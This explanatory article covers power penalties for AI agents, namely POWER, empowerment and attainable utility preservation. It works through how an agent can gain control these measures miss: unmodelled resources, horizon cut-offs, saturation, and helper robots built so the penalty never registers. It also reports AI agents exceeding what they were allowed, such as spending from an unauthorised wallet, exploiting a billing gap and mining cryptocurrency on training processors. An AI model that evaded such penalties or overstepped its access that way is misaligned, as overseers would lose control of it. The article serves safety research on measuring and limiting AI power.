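# Power an AI agent gains outside the features a power penalty measures

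## What does it mean to measure an agent's power over chosen features?

A power penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent's measured power changes or grows. The idea comes from AI safety research and responds to the worry that an agent could pursue a harmless-looking goal in a harmful way. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the example of an AI meant to filter spam out of an email account, which could also achieve its goal by shutting down the entire internet. Listing everything such a system must not do is hard, and the list grows as the system becomes more capable. A power penalty is meant to replace the list by letting the agent carry out its task provided that it does not gain much ability to do other things along the way.

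The penalty needs a numerical measure of power. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives two reasons for wanting one: it is needed to recognise an AI system that is amassing power, and to notice that people are gradually losing theirs to the systems around them. Researchers have proposed several measures, and applying any of them requires deciding which parts of the world count.

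A feature is a quantity one can compute from a complete description of the agent's world, such as a robot's position or an account balance. A featurisation is the chosen list of features that a measure takes into account. An omitted variable is something in the world that the agent can affect but the featurisation leaves out.

### States, actions and rewards

An invented, simplified example is a delivery robot in an office with three rooms and one supply cabinet. A state is a complete description of the robot's world at one moment. Here it consists of the room the robot is in and whether the cabinet is open or shut, so there are six states. At each step the robot takes an action, which can be moving, opening or shutting the cabinet, or doing nothing. A transition rule gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number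 to each state. Researchers call this arrangement a Markov decision process.

Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives a reward that arrives t steps from now a weight of γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of a reward now. The discount factor therefore sets a horizon, which is how far into the future rewards still have much effect on the measure. Some measures use a fixed number of steps as the horizon instead.

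The attainable value of a state is the most reward an agent could collect from there if it pursued a given goal. For example, a robot's goal might pay 1 for every step on which a cabinet is open. If the cabinet is shut and the robot waits one step before opening it, rewards begin two steps from now, and with γ = 0.9 they add up to 0.81 + 0.729 + …, or 8.1. Attainable value describes what the robot could do, even if its actual task has nothing to do with the cabinet and it never opens it.

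### POWER: an average over goals

On one prominent philosophical view, power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this view into a formula. Their measure, which they write as POWER, averages attainable value over a distribution D of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

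The formula takes the value V* attainable from state s, minus the reward for being in s now, and averages this difference over goals R drawn at random from D. It subtracts the current reward because the agent is already in s and cannot change that. The fraction in front rescales the average, which would otherwise usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose D gives every state an independent random reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave, such as being switched off, has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If the office robot can reach any of its six states in one step and stay there, its POWER is 6/7, the average of the largest of six draws.

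A state's POWER depends on D, the distribution over goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if D puts all its weight on the goal of being switched off, the switched-off state has the highest POWER. Their theorems about power-seeking therefore compare states across many rearrangements of a distribution. The formula also assumes that the agent acts optimally. Some sequence of choices would pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. For such cases, Turner and colleagues define a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about.

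### Empowerment: a count of outcomes

Empowerment makes no reference to goals. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into later states or observations. Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, wrote the standard introduction. One can picture the agent as sending a message by its choice of actions to a reader who sees only the outcome. Formally,

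$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(S';A\mid s)$$

where A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is what the agent's sensors register afterwards, and I is mutual information, the average number of bits that the outcome gives about the sequence. The maximum runs over all the ways of choosing sequences at random. As with attainable value, the agent need not carry any of them out.

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable end states. Each action sequence has exactly one outcome, so knowing the sequence removes all uncertainty about the outcome, and the mutual information equals the uncertainty there was before the sequence was known. That uncertainty is greatest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) shows that this is always possible by picking one action sequence for each reachable outcome and giving each sequence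 the same probability. The office robot can reach six end states, so its empowerment is about 2.58 bits. A robot that cannot change anything has only one possible outcome, so its empowerment is zero bits.

The first demonstration used a maze of ten by ten squares, with an agent that could move in four directions or stand still. Over five steps, its empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits in the most confined squares, where it could reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits in the most open ones, where it could reach 46. The score depends heavily on the number of steps, n. With one step, an agent in a tiny locked room can score the same as an agent in an open field. The maze agent could get from any square to any other in a hundred steps, so every square would score the same. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary, and they describe a small world in which the score keeps changing depending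 on whether n is odd or even.

Researchers have mostly designed agents to increase their empowerment, but it can also be penalised. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) note that Amodei and colleagues had considered limiting side effects by minimising an agent's empowerment, on the intuition that greater control tends to bring larger side effects. Turner and colleagues find the measure too sensitive to how actions are encoded, and propose a different penalty.

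### Attainable utility preservation: a change in what the agent could do

Their method is attainable utility preservation, or AUP. Turner described it in everyday terms on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. The designer specifies a partial goal, such as crossing the room, and subtracts a penalty for how much the agent changes its ability to achieve a range of other goals. The agent's reward becomes

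$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

R is the reward for the task. Each i is an auxiliary goal, a reward function used only to measure what the agent could achieve. Q_i(s,a) is the value the agent can attain for goal i if it first takes action a, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The sum in the numerator measures how much the action changes these attainable values, up or down, compared with doing nothing. The sum in the denominator puts the result on a common scale.

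The office robot has four auxiliary goals, one for standing in each of the three rooms and one for having the cabinet open. Each gives a reward of 1 per step. The cabinet is shut, and a clumsy action would jam it permanently. If the robot does nothing on this step, the attainable value is 10 for the room it already occupies and 8.1 for each of the other three goals, for a total of 34.3. Jamming the cabinet reduces the cabinet goal's value from 8.1 to 0 and doesn't change the others. The penalty is λ × 8.1/34.3, or about 0.24λ.

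The weight λ sets how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid such shifts. When λ is 0, there is no penalty. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be wrong, and use 0.67 by default. In their test worlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches the target, and after that it can get no reward for any auxiliary goal. The fraction in the formula then equals 1, so reaching a target worth 1 gives the agent only 1 − λ. This is negative when λ is above 1, which can stop the agent from finishing the task.

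AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Comparing the world with its starting state would penalise the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing it with a world in which the agent had never acted could encourage the agent to undo its own work. For example, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from disposal might collect the reward and then throw the vase away. AUP penalises gains in attainable value as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not deter an agent that hides from people who want to switch it off. Hiding preserves prospects that the agent would otherwise lose. Later variants penalise only gains.

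AUP has its own horizon problem. Suppose people will shut an agent down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is running. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now gives an attainable value of 250. Waiting one step gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step, and attainable value assumes that it would. The difference used in the penalty is only 1, even though the action determines whether anyone can turn the agent off. Turner and colleagues suggest using a model to simulate both choices further ahead before comparing them.

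### Where the features enter

The three formulas don't specify their own inputs, and the choice of features affects each one differently. For POWER, it determines which goals are averaged. If every reward function in D depends only on the chosen features, two states with the same features always earn the same reward. Empowerment counts outcomes, and the features determine which outcomes are distinct. For AUP, the features limit what the auxiliary goals can refer to. The same office robot therefore gets different power scores depending on whether the cabinet is one of the chosen features.

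| Measure | What the features restrict | Rooms and cabinet | Rooms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER, random rewards | the goals in the average | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Empowerment, one step | the outcomes counted | 2.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| AUP penalty for jamming the cabinet | the auxiliary goals | 0.24 λ | 0 |

The robot and the office are the same in both columns. Taking the cabinet off the list removes one bit of empowerment, the bit that records whether the cabinet is open.

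Armstrong and Levinstein made the list of features unusually explicit. They penalize impact rather than power as such, using the general form U = u − μR, where u is the AI's task, R measures its impact and μ is a weight like λ. In one version, they describe the world by a very large number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treat any two worlds with the same values as equivalent. R is the largest difference that switching the AI on makes to the probability of any combination of values. They wanted millions if not billions of variables, broad and diverse enough that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them.

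At the other extreme, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, ran AUP with a single auxiliary goal in a video-game world. They let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each 25-by-25-cell view of the game into one number, which they used as the auxiliary reward.

### Measured outcomes and modelled dynamics

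A variable left out of the featurisation can still affect the calculation. Working out what an agent could achieve requires a model that predicts the results of each action, and that model may track many variables that the measure doesn't count. A variable can therefore be a measured outcome, whose final value enters the score, part of the modelled dynamics, which are used to predict other things, or both.

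In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) use a matrix F to describe how the agent's actions change the entire future state, and a second matrix C, which they call a sensor, to select the components of that state that count. Empowerment depends on the product CF. The dynamics run on the full state whatever C contains, and when C selects every component, the measure reduces to the original definition of empowerment. They report that the precise choice of sensors matters for the behaviour that emerges.

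An older experiment by Klyubin and colleagues, which Salge and colleagues describe, shows both roles. An agent moves about a grid with a box at the centre, which it can push in only some versions of the experiment. Its sensors always register its own position, and in half the versions they also register the box's position.

When the agent can push the box and its sensors register the box, empowerment is higher near the box, because different routes to the same square leave the box in different places. If the sensors don't register the box, empowerment is the same everywhere, even though the agent can still push it. If the box can't move, it blocks some routes and lowers empowerment nearby by the same amount whether or not the sensors register it. So an omitted variable can still change the score when it alters what the agent can do to the chosen features, but the score doesn't count control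 over the omitted variable itself.

Recent papers on empowerment similarly distinguish observations from states. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses "observation empowerment", which counts what the agent's sensors register. It treats "state empowerment", which counts the full state of the environment, as a stronger setting that authors should flag explicitly. A lemma in *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) states that sensing is a bottleneck for observation empowerment, since actions affect the final observation only through the world's state and the agent's sensing channel. The same paper warns that observation empowerment can also overstate an agent's influence on the world, because an agent that can write directly to its own sensor readings can produce many different observations without changing anything outside.

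### Why designers leave things out

The most immediate obstacle to counting the full state, which otherwise looks like the obvious choice, is the amount of computation it takes. With five actions there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and about 95 trillion sequences of twenty. Using goals also takes a lot of computation, since the agent has to learn an attainable value for each one. The first AUP experiments used worlds with dozens of states and random goals defined over all of them. The video game has billions of states, and Turner and colleagues judged that learning values for random goals over its full observations would take an extreme amount of experience, so they compressed the view to one number. The problem persists in current work. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that AI systems manage human power explicitly, but it leaves it to a follow-up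 paper to estimate its metrics in worlds too large for exact calculation.

Designers also cannot count states they cannot observe. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, define their version of empowerment over the hidden state of the environment, but an agent that browses the web or uses software tools receives only text. The same state can appear as "the agent is at (1,2)" or "located at x=1, y=2", and a method that counts distinct texts would treat these as two states. Song and colleagues therefore use a neural network to map each text to a compact vector, so that different wordings of one situation get similar vectors. In two small text games, their estimates had rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94 with the directly calculated values. Unlike the definition above, their quantity measures the influence of the actions the agent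 tends to take, rather than the most influence it could have.

Even with unlimited computing power, it would make sense to measure power over only some features, because much of what an agent can affect matters to no one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct cases in which an AI assistant that maximises a person's empowerment prefers an interface with enormous influence over details irrelevant to all of the person's possible goals, even when another interface would let the person achieve every goal they might hold. A measure that counts everything can also fail to distinguish between states. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent whose sensors record every action it has ever taken. Every action sequence then leads to a different reading, so empowerment is the same everywhere, however free or confined the agent is. Some selection seems unavoidable if the measure is to be useful, so the practical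 choice is between sets of features, each of which leaves out some variables.

Now suppose the office has a supply account and the robot finds a way to place orders on it. A featurisation that covers only the rooms and the cabinet has no goals about money and no outcomes that record the account's balance, so a measure of power based on it would not show the robot's new ability to spend the office's money.

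## How can an agent gain control that the measure does not register?

An agent can often convert something a power measure omits into something the measure includes. For example, the agent can use money to buy equipment, or computing power to make better plans. The measure registers this conversion only if its world model includes the conversion and the result is a measured feature that arrives soon enough to count.

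A scheduling agent runs a delivery van on one of two routes. The route is the only feature in the featurisation. The agent also holds a balance of m coins, which is an omitted variable. At each step it can set the route, earn one coin or, if it has at least five coins, pay five for permanent access to six more routes. The van stays on its route until the agent sets another. The world model used for the measure contains all these rules, including those about coins.

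With an empty account, the agent needs seven steps to set a new route: five to earn the coins, one to buy access and one to set the route. Each coin it already holds saves a step, so with a balance of m coins, up to five, it needs 7 − m steps.

### A fixed horizon

Suppose the designer measures empowerment over routes and looks three steps ahead. The world is deterministic, so the reading is the base-2 logarithm of the number of routes the van could be on after three steps. With a balance of 0 to 3, the agent can only choose between the two original routes, so the reading is 1 bit. With a balance of 4, it can earn a coin, buy access and set a new route in exactly three steps. It can then reach eight routes, so the reading is 3 bits.

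The first three coins don't change the reading, and the fourth triples it. An agent that stops at three coins shows no gain in measured power, although it has cut the distance to a new route from seven steps to four. A penalty on increases in the reading would not apply up to that point. If the agent later earns the fourth coin, the penalty applies, but by then the agent is only three steps from using a route that it couldn't use before. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the penalty, since it could be keeping three coins as an ordinary reserve.

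Physical distance can have the same effect. Salge and colleagues describe work by Anthony and colleagues that compared a state's empowerment with its centrality, meaning how few steps separate it from other states. In a grid world with a pushable box, the two were correlated except when the agent was too far away to reach the box within the horizon.

A longer horizon moves the threshold. With four steps the jump comes at the third coin, and with five steps at the second. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a paper about planning by AI agents built on language models, proves a related result. For any lookahead of k steps that is shorter than the whole task, it constructs a world with a good action and a decoy. Neither action earns a reward in the first k steps, and the good one earns a reward at step k + 1, so a planner that looks k steps ahead values them equally. The scheduling agent with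 three coins is in a similar position, since its new route is four steps away and the measure covers three steps.

The designer could extend the horizon to all seven steps, but saving would still not change the reading. An agent with no coins can reach any of the eight routes within seven steps, so its reading is 3 bits from the start, which is the most that eight routes allow. This reading is correct about which routes the agent can reach, but it is the same for an agent that has done all the saving and an agent that has done none, just as every square of the maze scores the same at a hundred steps.

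Long horizons also take a lot of computation, and a shortcut can bring the problem back. Salge and colleagues describe a method that examines short action sequences, keeps the few that contribute most to empowerment, and continues from where those end. When several sequences lead to the same end state, the method keeps only one. If it compares end states by route alone, it treats earning three coins and leaving the van where it is as the same result, and has no reason to keep the sequence that earned the coins. If it continues from the end state with an empty account, it may never find the new routes, however many times it repeats the process.

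### Discounting instead of a cut-off

Discounting replaces the sharp edge of the horizon with a gradual decline. Take a goal that pays 1 once, when the van first runs a particular new route. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the attainable value of that goal is 0.9 to the power of the number of steps needed:

$$V(m)=0.9^{\,7-m}\ \text{ for } m\le 5,\qquad V(m)=0.9^{2}\ \text{ for } m>5$$

The agent's attainable value is 0.478 with no coins, 0.729 with four and 0.81 with five. Each of the first five coins raises it by about 11%, with no threshold at which it jumps, so an agent that stops at three coins still reaches 0.656.

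| Balance | Steps to a new route | Empowerment, three steps | Empowerment, seven steps | Attainable value of a new route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.478 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.656 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0.729 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0.81 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0.81 |

AUP would also respond to the saving if its auxiliary goals included the new routes. An agent with an empty account can be on a new route in seven steps if it earns a coin now, or in eight if it first does nothing for a step. The attainable values are 0.478 and 0.430, a difference of 0.048 for each new route. The difference grows to 0.073 for the fifth coin because the purchase is closer.

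Empowerment can use discounting too. *The Geometry of Empowerment* replaces the fixed number of steps with a random one, and the discount factor determines how large it tends to be. With γ = 0.9, the probability of running for at least seven steps is 0.478, the same number as the attainable value above. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) sums empowerment over many horizons, giving less weight to longer ones. For the scheduling agent, summing over horizons of one to ten steps with a factor of 0.9 gives 10.2 with no coins, 14.1 with three and 17.5 with five. Schneider and colleagues designed their sum to train agents that seek empowerment, but a penalty could use it too.

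The choice of discount factor still matters a lot. In one of the small test worlds in *Conservative Agency*, AUP got its best results with a factor of about 0.996. Much lower factors led to a large penalty for just moving around, because the auxiliary values then depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings. But at 0.996, going from no coins to five raises the attainable value of a new route by 2%, from 0.972 to 0.992, compared with 69% at 0.9.

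A short calculation shows why no single factor suits every kind of saving. If the new route is d steps away, one more coin raises the attainable value by

$$\gamma^{\,d-1}-\gamma^{\,d}=\gamma^{\,d-1}(1-\gamma)$$

When an agent is d steps from a goal, moving one step closer changes the attainable value most if the discount factor γ is (d − 1)/d, which is about 0.86 for seven steps and 0.99 for a hundred. With a factor of 0.9, a coin saved towards a purchase a hundred steps away changes the value by about three millionths. If an agent has to learn its attainable values from experience, its estimation errors would probably be much larger. So discounting removes the exact point at which an agent can stop unnoticed, but the changes from very slow accumulation may still be too small to detect.

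### Money beyond what the measured goals can use

The last row of the table shows a different problem, which is that the measure has saturated. With 5,000 coins, the attainable value of a new route is still 0.81, because five coins are enough to buy access and more money doesn't shorten the two steps needed to buy it and set the route. Under AUP, each coin from the sixth to the five-thousandth adds nothing to the penalty, because the agent is equally far from every route whether it earns the coin or does nothing.

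With discounting, the measure therefore registers money that serves the measured goals, but not money beyond what those goals can use. This is consistent with a general result in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). If an agent gains new options, and its old ones remain available at the same value and without extra cost, the best value it can attain for a goal cannot fall, but it need not rise. The paper also notes that a resource may be irrelevant to a particular objective, and that more resources do not automatically improve outcomes. The flat reading is accurate for someone who only wants to run delivery routes, because 4,995 extra coins don't help them do that.

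POWER still has a ceiling when it averages over many goals. Turner and colleagues prove that a state's POWER can never exceed the average, across goals, of the highest reward any state gives. If every goal gives each of the eight routes an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the ceiling is 8/9, the average of the largest of eight draws. A larger balance cannot raise POWER above 8/9 if the goals concern only routes. As the discount factor approaches 1, POWER approaches 8/9 at every balance, including zero, for the same reason that seven-step empowerment was flat.

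### Three gaps

The measure can therefore miss the scheduling agent's gains for three reasons. The world model may not track the variable, the variable may serve only ends that no one measures, or the conversion into measured control may fall outside the horizon. The calculations so far have used a complete model, so only the last two have appeared. A repair for one of these problems often does nothing for another.

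#### The model does not track the variable

If the world model leaves out the account, it predicts that earning a coin has no effect and that no purchase is possible. Empowerment over routes is then 1 bit at every balance and over every horizon, because the model never predicts more than two routes. The attainable value of a new route is always zero. Listing the balance as a feature doesn't help while the model can't predict it. The designer has to add the account, and what it can buy, to the model.

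A model could also include the account but fail to distinguish one balance from another. The reading would then be the same for every balance, so saving could not change it. Salge and colleagues report a related general result that an agent unable to tell which state the world is in will calculate, on average, no more empowerment than one that can.

*RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for agents that carry out AI research, gave each agent a budget for the platform's services but billed the agent's use of its own underlying model separately. In one run, an agent built on Opus 5 used this gap to send requests to other models through the separately billed channel, and it checked that its remaining balance hadn't changed. It made 15 successful requests, worth about six cents, before the experimenters stopped the run. The sum was tiny and a budget is not a power measure, but the agent gained the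 use of other models without drawing on the budget meant to limit its spending. A separate monitoring agent caught it by following activity across all the services instead of only the budget.

An agent can also gain unmeasured control by acquiring more computing power. Extra processors might help the scheduling agent find better plans, but attainable value would not reflect the improvement, because it is calculated as if the agent already planned perfectly.

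The variant of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows about is a better fit here. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with a world that has five end states, two of which are almost impossible to discover by trial and error. With uniform random rewards and a discount factor of 1, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. It scores 3/4 once it learns to reach three of the end states, and 5/6 when it can reach all five. Standard POWER is 5/6 throughout. If extra computing power speeds up this learning, the variant will register the gain as it happens. But to predict the gain, the designer would need a model of how much better the agent would plan with more processors, which seems much harder to build than a model of a bank account.

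#### The variable serves only unmeasured ends

Now suppose the model is complete and correctly predicts that 5,000 coins would be enough to rent a warehouse or pay people to act for the agent. If no measured feature concerns warehouses or people, the measure gives the same reading as it did with five coins. Neither a better model nor a longer horizon would change that. The designer has to add outcomes or goals to those the measure counts.

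Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare interfaces that show how large this gap can be. In one example, a person has four possible goals and a board of seven switches unrelated to any of them. At each of three steps, the person can flip one switch or none. That allows 512 different sequences of events, or 9 bits of empowerment, but the person cannot attain any of the four goals, and every goal-based score is zero. A different interface has only about 3.7 bits of empowerment but guarantees that the person can attain whichever goal they choose.

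If someone forgets to list a goal that depends on the switches, a penalty on an AI agent would register zero power even though the agent has 9 bits of control. *The Geometry of Empowerment* finds a related mismatch, in which a highly empowered state may give an agent no advantage in adapting to the possible rewards when they vary much more in some directions than in others.

Two reported incidents show the difference between resources that help with a measured goal and resources that don't. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* describes a June 2026 case in which an agent had no funds to pay a network fee its task required, so it spent test currency from a wallet it had no permission to use. A measure of what the agent could accomplish on the task would have risen when the agent gained access to the wallet, if the model included the wallet.

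Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes ROME, an agent developed by researchers at a laboratory associated with Alibaba. ROME used processors meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency, which its assigned task did not require. The mining need not have changed a measure restricted to the outcomes of that task. A cloud firewall detected the mining and other violations of security policy.

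Making a resource a measured feature doesn't ensure that a power measure registers how much of it an agent holds, because that also depends on how the measure uses the feature. Money in a bank account was among the early examples of what empowerment could cover, according to Salge and colleagues. But empowerment counts the different balances an agent could bring about, and the size of its current balance doesn't enter the count directly. If the designer makes the scheduling agent's balance a measured feature, the agent can reach 24 combinations of route and balance in three steps whether it starts with five coins or 5,000, so its empowerment is about 4.6 bits in both cases. An auxiliary goal whose reward is proportional to the balance would have a much higher attainable value at 5,000 coins than at five.

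Another option is to compare what an agent acquires with what its task requires. For a scheduling agent that needs only the new routes, every coin after the fifth is surplus, whatever the agent might do with it. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, made this kind of comparison when they tested seven leading language models as system administrators. They defined the minimum resources and permissions for each task and had other language models flag anything beyond that. Across 2,800 tasks, the corrected estimates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5% per model. When they explicitly prompted models to seek power, the test detected it every time.

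This approach is attractive for surplus resources because it doesn't need a list of everything money or computing power could be used for. But it needs a judgement about what each task requires, and Azarm and colleagues found that their automated judges tended to be too strict. They revised the judges' instructions and used human labels to correct the results. Their test can also only count resources that someone is monitoring, and it measures what an agent has done, whereas a power penalty is supposed to measure what the agent could do next.

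#### The conversion falls outside the horizon

In the example of the agent with three coins, this gap occurs on its own. The model includes the coins and the new routes are measured, but a new route is four steps away and the measure covers only the next three. The same problem can occur over a longer period with computing power. Suppose the scheduling agent acquires processors and needs a month to train a system that can manage the six extra routes. A measure that covers only the next week will not change on the day the agent acquires the processors.

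The natural fix is to use a longer horizon with discounting, or a weighted sum over several horizons, but the designer still needs some idea of how long the conversion takes. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues simulated the effects of each action up to nine steps ahead. The exact number of steps made little difference to their results, as long as it left time for the relevant interaction. That interaction is easy to identify in a small grid world, but it is harder to estimate how long an agent might hold money before spending it.

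Another way to close this gap is to add an auxiliary goal tied directly to the balance, so that the measure registers each coin before the agent buys anything. But this also penalises coins that the agent would never have spent, because a balance of three coins could be a small reserve or the start of a large accumulation.

A designer with a simulator can work out which gap is responsible by changing one thing at a time. The designer can first give the simulated agent 5,000 coins and check whether the model predicts that it can do anything new. If it doesn't, the account or its uses are missing from the model. If it does, the designer can compare the measure's readings for the agent's actual balance and a larger one at increasingly long horizons. A difference that appears only at some horizons suggests a timing problem. If the readings agree at every horizon, even with discounting, the extra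 money probably serves goals outside the featurisation.

A measure can have more than one gap, so a correct repair to one of them may appear to fail. If the model has no account, the three-coin agent's reading stays at 1 bit when the designer lengthens the horizon from three steps to four. It also stays at 1 bit if the designer adds the account but keeps the three-step horizon. The reading rises to 3 bits only when the designer makes both changes.

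## What if the power is held by a machine the agent builds or a person who relies on it?

The scheduling agent held its own coins, so a measure with a complete model, the right goals and a long enough horizon would have counted them. Even such a measure can miss control that the agent doesn't exercise itself. For example, an agent could build a second machine and leave it to do what the penalty discourages, or a person could get used to following the agent's advice.

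### A robot that builds a second robot

Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the low-impact paper with Levinstein, described the case of the second machine in 2020. A robot stands in a very long corridor with a blue button at the far end. It gets a task reward of 1 for every turn a robot is on the button. Each turn, it can move one square in any direction, handle objects in the eight squares around it, or do nothing. Every third square along one wall has an alcove containing a teleporter. A robot that steps onto a teleporter can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

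The designer wants the robot to reach the blue button without gaining that power, so they add an AUP penalty with one auxiliary goal, a large reward for standing on a red button. The robot can reach the red button only by teleporting, so its attainable value for that goal depends on how far it is from a teleporter.

Suppose, for example, that the red button is worth 1,000, the discount factor is 0.9, and the penalty is the change in attainable value. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter and needs a third turn to teleport to the red button, so its attainable value is 1,000 × 0.9³, or 729. One square nearer to the teleporter the value would be 810, and one square further away it would be 656. Either step would incur a penalty of more than 70, but the robot can never earn more than 10 in total from the blue button. The robot therefore stays exactly two moves from a teleporter. The alcoves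 are alternately one and two squares deep, so it zigzags down the corridor and reaches the blue button without teleporting, as the designer intended.

Armstrong then supposes that the robot can build and program a helper from materials within reach. It assembles the helper in a neighbouring square without moving nearer to or further from a teleporter. Throughout the construction, the robot's quickest way to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter rather than use the helper, so its attainable value stays at 729 and it receives no penalty.

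From the time the helper starts running, the first robot does nothing. AUP compares each action with doing nothing, so the penalty is now zero whatever the helper does, even though the helper can go anywhere. The helper walks two squares to a teleporter and teleports to the blue button, which takes three turns. The first robot therefore does better by building a helper whenever walking to the button would take it more than three turns longer than the construction.

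Penalising only gains in power makes things worse, because the helper could then take the first robot apart. Even a penalty on both gains and losses might not prevent this. The helper could commit to teleporting to the red button if the first robot ever asked, and then dismantle the robot. The first robot never asks, but its ability to ask keeps its attainable value from falling.

### Why the penalty doesn't follow the helper

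AUP calculates attainable value by assuming that only the first robot switches to the auxiliary goal. It treats the helper's program as part of the environment, like the position of a wall.

Armstrong's longer account, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, shows this in a different layout. The penalty compares the robot's attainable value with what it would have been if the robot had never acted, and its first version counts only increases. The red button is eight moves from the start, and the robot is penalized on any square closer to it than that. The short way to the blue button crosses those squares. The robot can avoid them with a 28-turn detour, but a helper can take the short way in nine turns, so building one is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19.

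When the helper passes right beside the red button, the first robot is still eight moves away and its attainable value hasn't changed. The first robot avoids the penalty only because it has given up some control over the helper it built and cannot redirect it. If it could order the helper to change direction, and the helper would obey, it could get the red button pressed in one turn, and the penalty would register that.

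The obvious fix is to count what the helper could do as well, but then the designer needs a rule for recognising helpers. Armstrong compares the helper to a boulder rolling past the red button. Programming keeps the helper from turning, just as momentum keeps the boulder from turning. It is hard to write a general rule that counts the turn the helper might have made but ignores the boulder's.

In this layout, the helper still cannot press the red button. If it headed for the button, the first robot could collect the auxiliary reward just by waiting, so the first robot's attainable value would rise. The penalty now applies to pressing the button rather than to being able to press it, which is a much weaker restriction. In the teleporter example, even this restriction disappears once the first robot stops acting.

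*Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong's summary of his results, concludes that helpers let an agent become stronger than a penalty of this kind allows, but not weaker. For example, a robot that gives its only pair of legs to an independent helper can no longer reach the red button, and a penalty on losses still counts that loss. He therefore thinks the problem is worse for AUP, which is meant to limit an agent's power, than for relative reachability, which penalizes losing the ability to reach states of the world.

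The 2023 review *Low impact agency* calls both of these measures "indexical" because they refer to what one particular agent can attain. Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of variables, by contrast, concerns only the state of the world, so it makes no difference which machine changed the air pressure in Dhaka. The review adds that extra power would still make it easier to cause large changes under such a measure.

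The review also calls the helper a symptom of a more general issue, and Armstrong's longer account gives a version without a helper. Suppose the robot can lock itself so that it cannot turn while walking. It can then walk straight past the red button without any rise in attainable value, because it can no longer turn towards the button. The penalty depends on the agent's possible future actions, so an agent can lower the penalty by restricting those actions in advance.

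### What the builder needs

Armstrong's *In theory* gives a general argument that isn't limited to two small grids. He supposes that the robot can build a helper in a single action, and that the helper can see the robot's policy and take itself apart. The robot programs the helper to dismantle itself if the robot switches to an auxiliary goal on the next turn, and otherwise to pursue the task. AUP calculates attainable value as if the robot did switch. The helper would then be gone, and the robot could attain only as much as if it had never built one. Since the robot doesn't actually switch, the helper stays.

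Armstrong assumes for simplicity that the description of a state doesn't record whether a helper exists, since detecting one is hard. This makes the helper an omitted variable. But he notes that his argument doesn't depend on this assumption, so adding "a helper exists" to the list of features would not be enough to block the argument.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the robot builds its helper in a single action. Real construction takes many steps, and any of them could change what the robot can attain. A nearly finished helper that the robot can still reprogram would be useful for almost any goal, including the auxiliary ones. To avoid the penalty, the robot therefore has to fix the program first and build the helper around it. Armstrong says this is the part of his argument most open to criticism. He shows that penalty-free construction is possible in particular layouts, and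 expects a superintelligent agent to manage it in most situations because nobody has shown that it can't. That is reason for concern, but it falls well short of proving that the agent could.

The robot also needs suitable materials and enough understanding of the penalty to plan around it. Alex Turner, the lead author of the AUP papers, accepted the example but pointed out that it implicitly expands the robot's abilities to include making requests of another machine and writing arbitrary programs into it. A robot that can only carry parcels could not follow the plan. An AI agent with permission to write and run software is already closer to having the required abilities.

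### Turner's repair and the reply to it

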